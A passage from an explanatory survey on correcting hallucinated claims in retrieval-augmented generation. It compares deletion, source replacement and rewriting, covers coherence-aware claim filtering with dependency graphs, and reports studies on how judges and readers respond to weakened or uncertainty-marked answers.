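A system can also correct an unsupported claim using the retrieved text. It could change the flood claim to say that two arches were damaged, which tells the reader more than a vaguer version would. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared correction with deletion on 916 RAG answers that a detector had flagged. A verifier marked 3,014 of the answers' 7,926 claims for repair. One version of the system deleted those claims, another tried to replace each with a fragment of the source, and a third had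 a language model rewrite each one. The last two rejected any edit that added new names, dates or numbers or that failed a second check, and deleted the claim if no edit passed.

One claim was that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source included the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both details, while the other two methods kept the prison term. But source replacement could also fail badly, and once replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a complaint about the menu.

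Three language models then judged whether each answer contained a hallucination. The last three columns show how far each method reduced the share of answers with one, in percentage points:

| Method | Claims kept | Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 62.0% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replace from source | 71.6% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

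All three judges ranked deletion first and rewriting last. Part of deletion's advantage comes from shorter answers, which give a judge fewer statements to fault. The sizes of the reductions are unreliable, because the judges agreed with human annotators on only 26%, 22% and 2% of the answers the annotators considered clean.

The verifier caused much of the content loss. Among claims matched to human annotations, it caught 86% of the unsupported ones but also flagged 27% of the others. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers that people had marked as clean. When the system deleted flagged claims, those answers kept only about three-quarters of their text. Rewriting reduced the loss from these false alarms, but the system still deleted more than half of the flagged claims because no acceptable edit was available.

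### Claims that depend on one another

Deleting a claim can make a later one meaningless. Rubin-Toles and colleagues discuss a solution to a mathematics problem in which the slope of a line is calculated in two ways and the two results are set equal. Ordinary filtering removed the second calculation but kept the step "setting these equal". Each remaining step was correct by itself, but a reader could not follow the argument.

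An ordered list of claims is called coherently factual if each claim follows from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. To enforce this, GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims rely on which. The filter then removes any claim whose supporting steps are missing, and the conformal calculation sets its threshold using groups of claims connected in the graph.

On competition mathematics, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. The share of error-free outputs with a correct final answer was the same as with ordinary filtering, so the stricter standard did not make solutions less complete. The outputs were also easier to build on. When GPT was asked to fill in the gaps in a solution filtered at α = 0.05, its error rate fell from 28% to 10%, but only to 26% after ordinary filtering.

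The approach suits arguments better than collections of facts. For biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles, because a person's birthplace does not follow from their profession. Most claims in the Tarnwick answer are also independent of one another. But when a RAG answer compares two companies' liabilities, the comparison depends on both figures, and a filter that removes either figure should also remove the comparison.

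### How readers respond

The measures so far count claims or information, which may differ from what readers value. Goren and colleagues had language models judge the overall usefulness of 100 pairs of answers, each containing an original and a version with weakened claims. The judges preferred the weakened answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, and called the rest ties. For GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five generators, they preferred the original in 12 pairs and the weakened answer in 3. Its original answers were often just as correct and more specific, so weakening them removed detail for little benefit. One person judged 30 of the 100 pairs and agreed with the models' majority on 25.

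Experiments suggest that warning users about a model's uncertainty can have unintended effects. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), wording that expresses uncertainty can change how much people rely on a language model, and citations can increase trust even when they support a claim only weakly. In a large experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at spotting its errors. Marking it on the relations stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. Showing it for relations or for the whole output also made people less confident in their own final answers.

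These experiments tested displays of uncertainty, not hedged sentences or answers with claims removed. They are still a reason to be cautious about labelling a filtered answer as checked, because readers might then verify less of it themselves, even though the filter lets some unsupported claims through.
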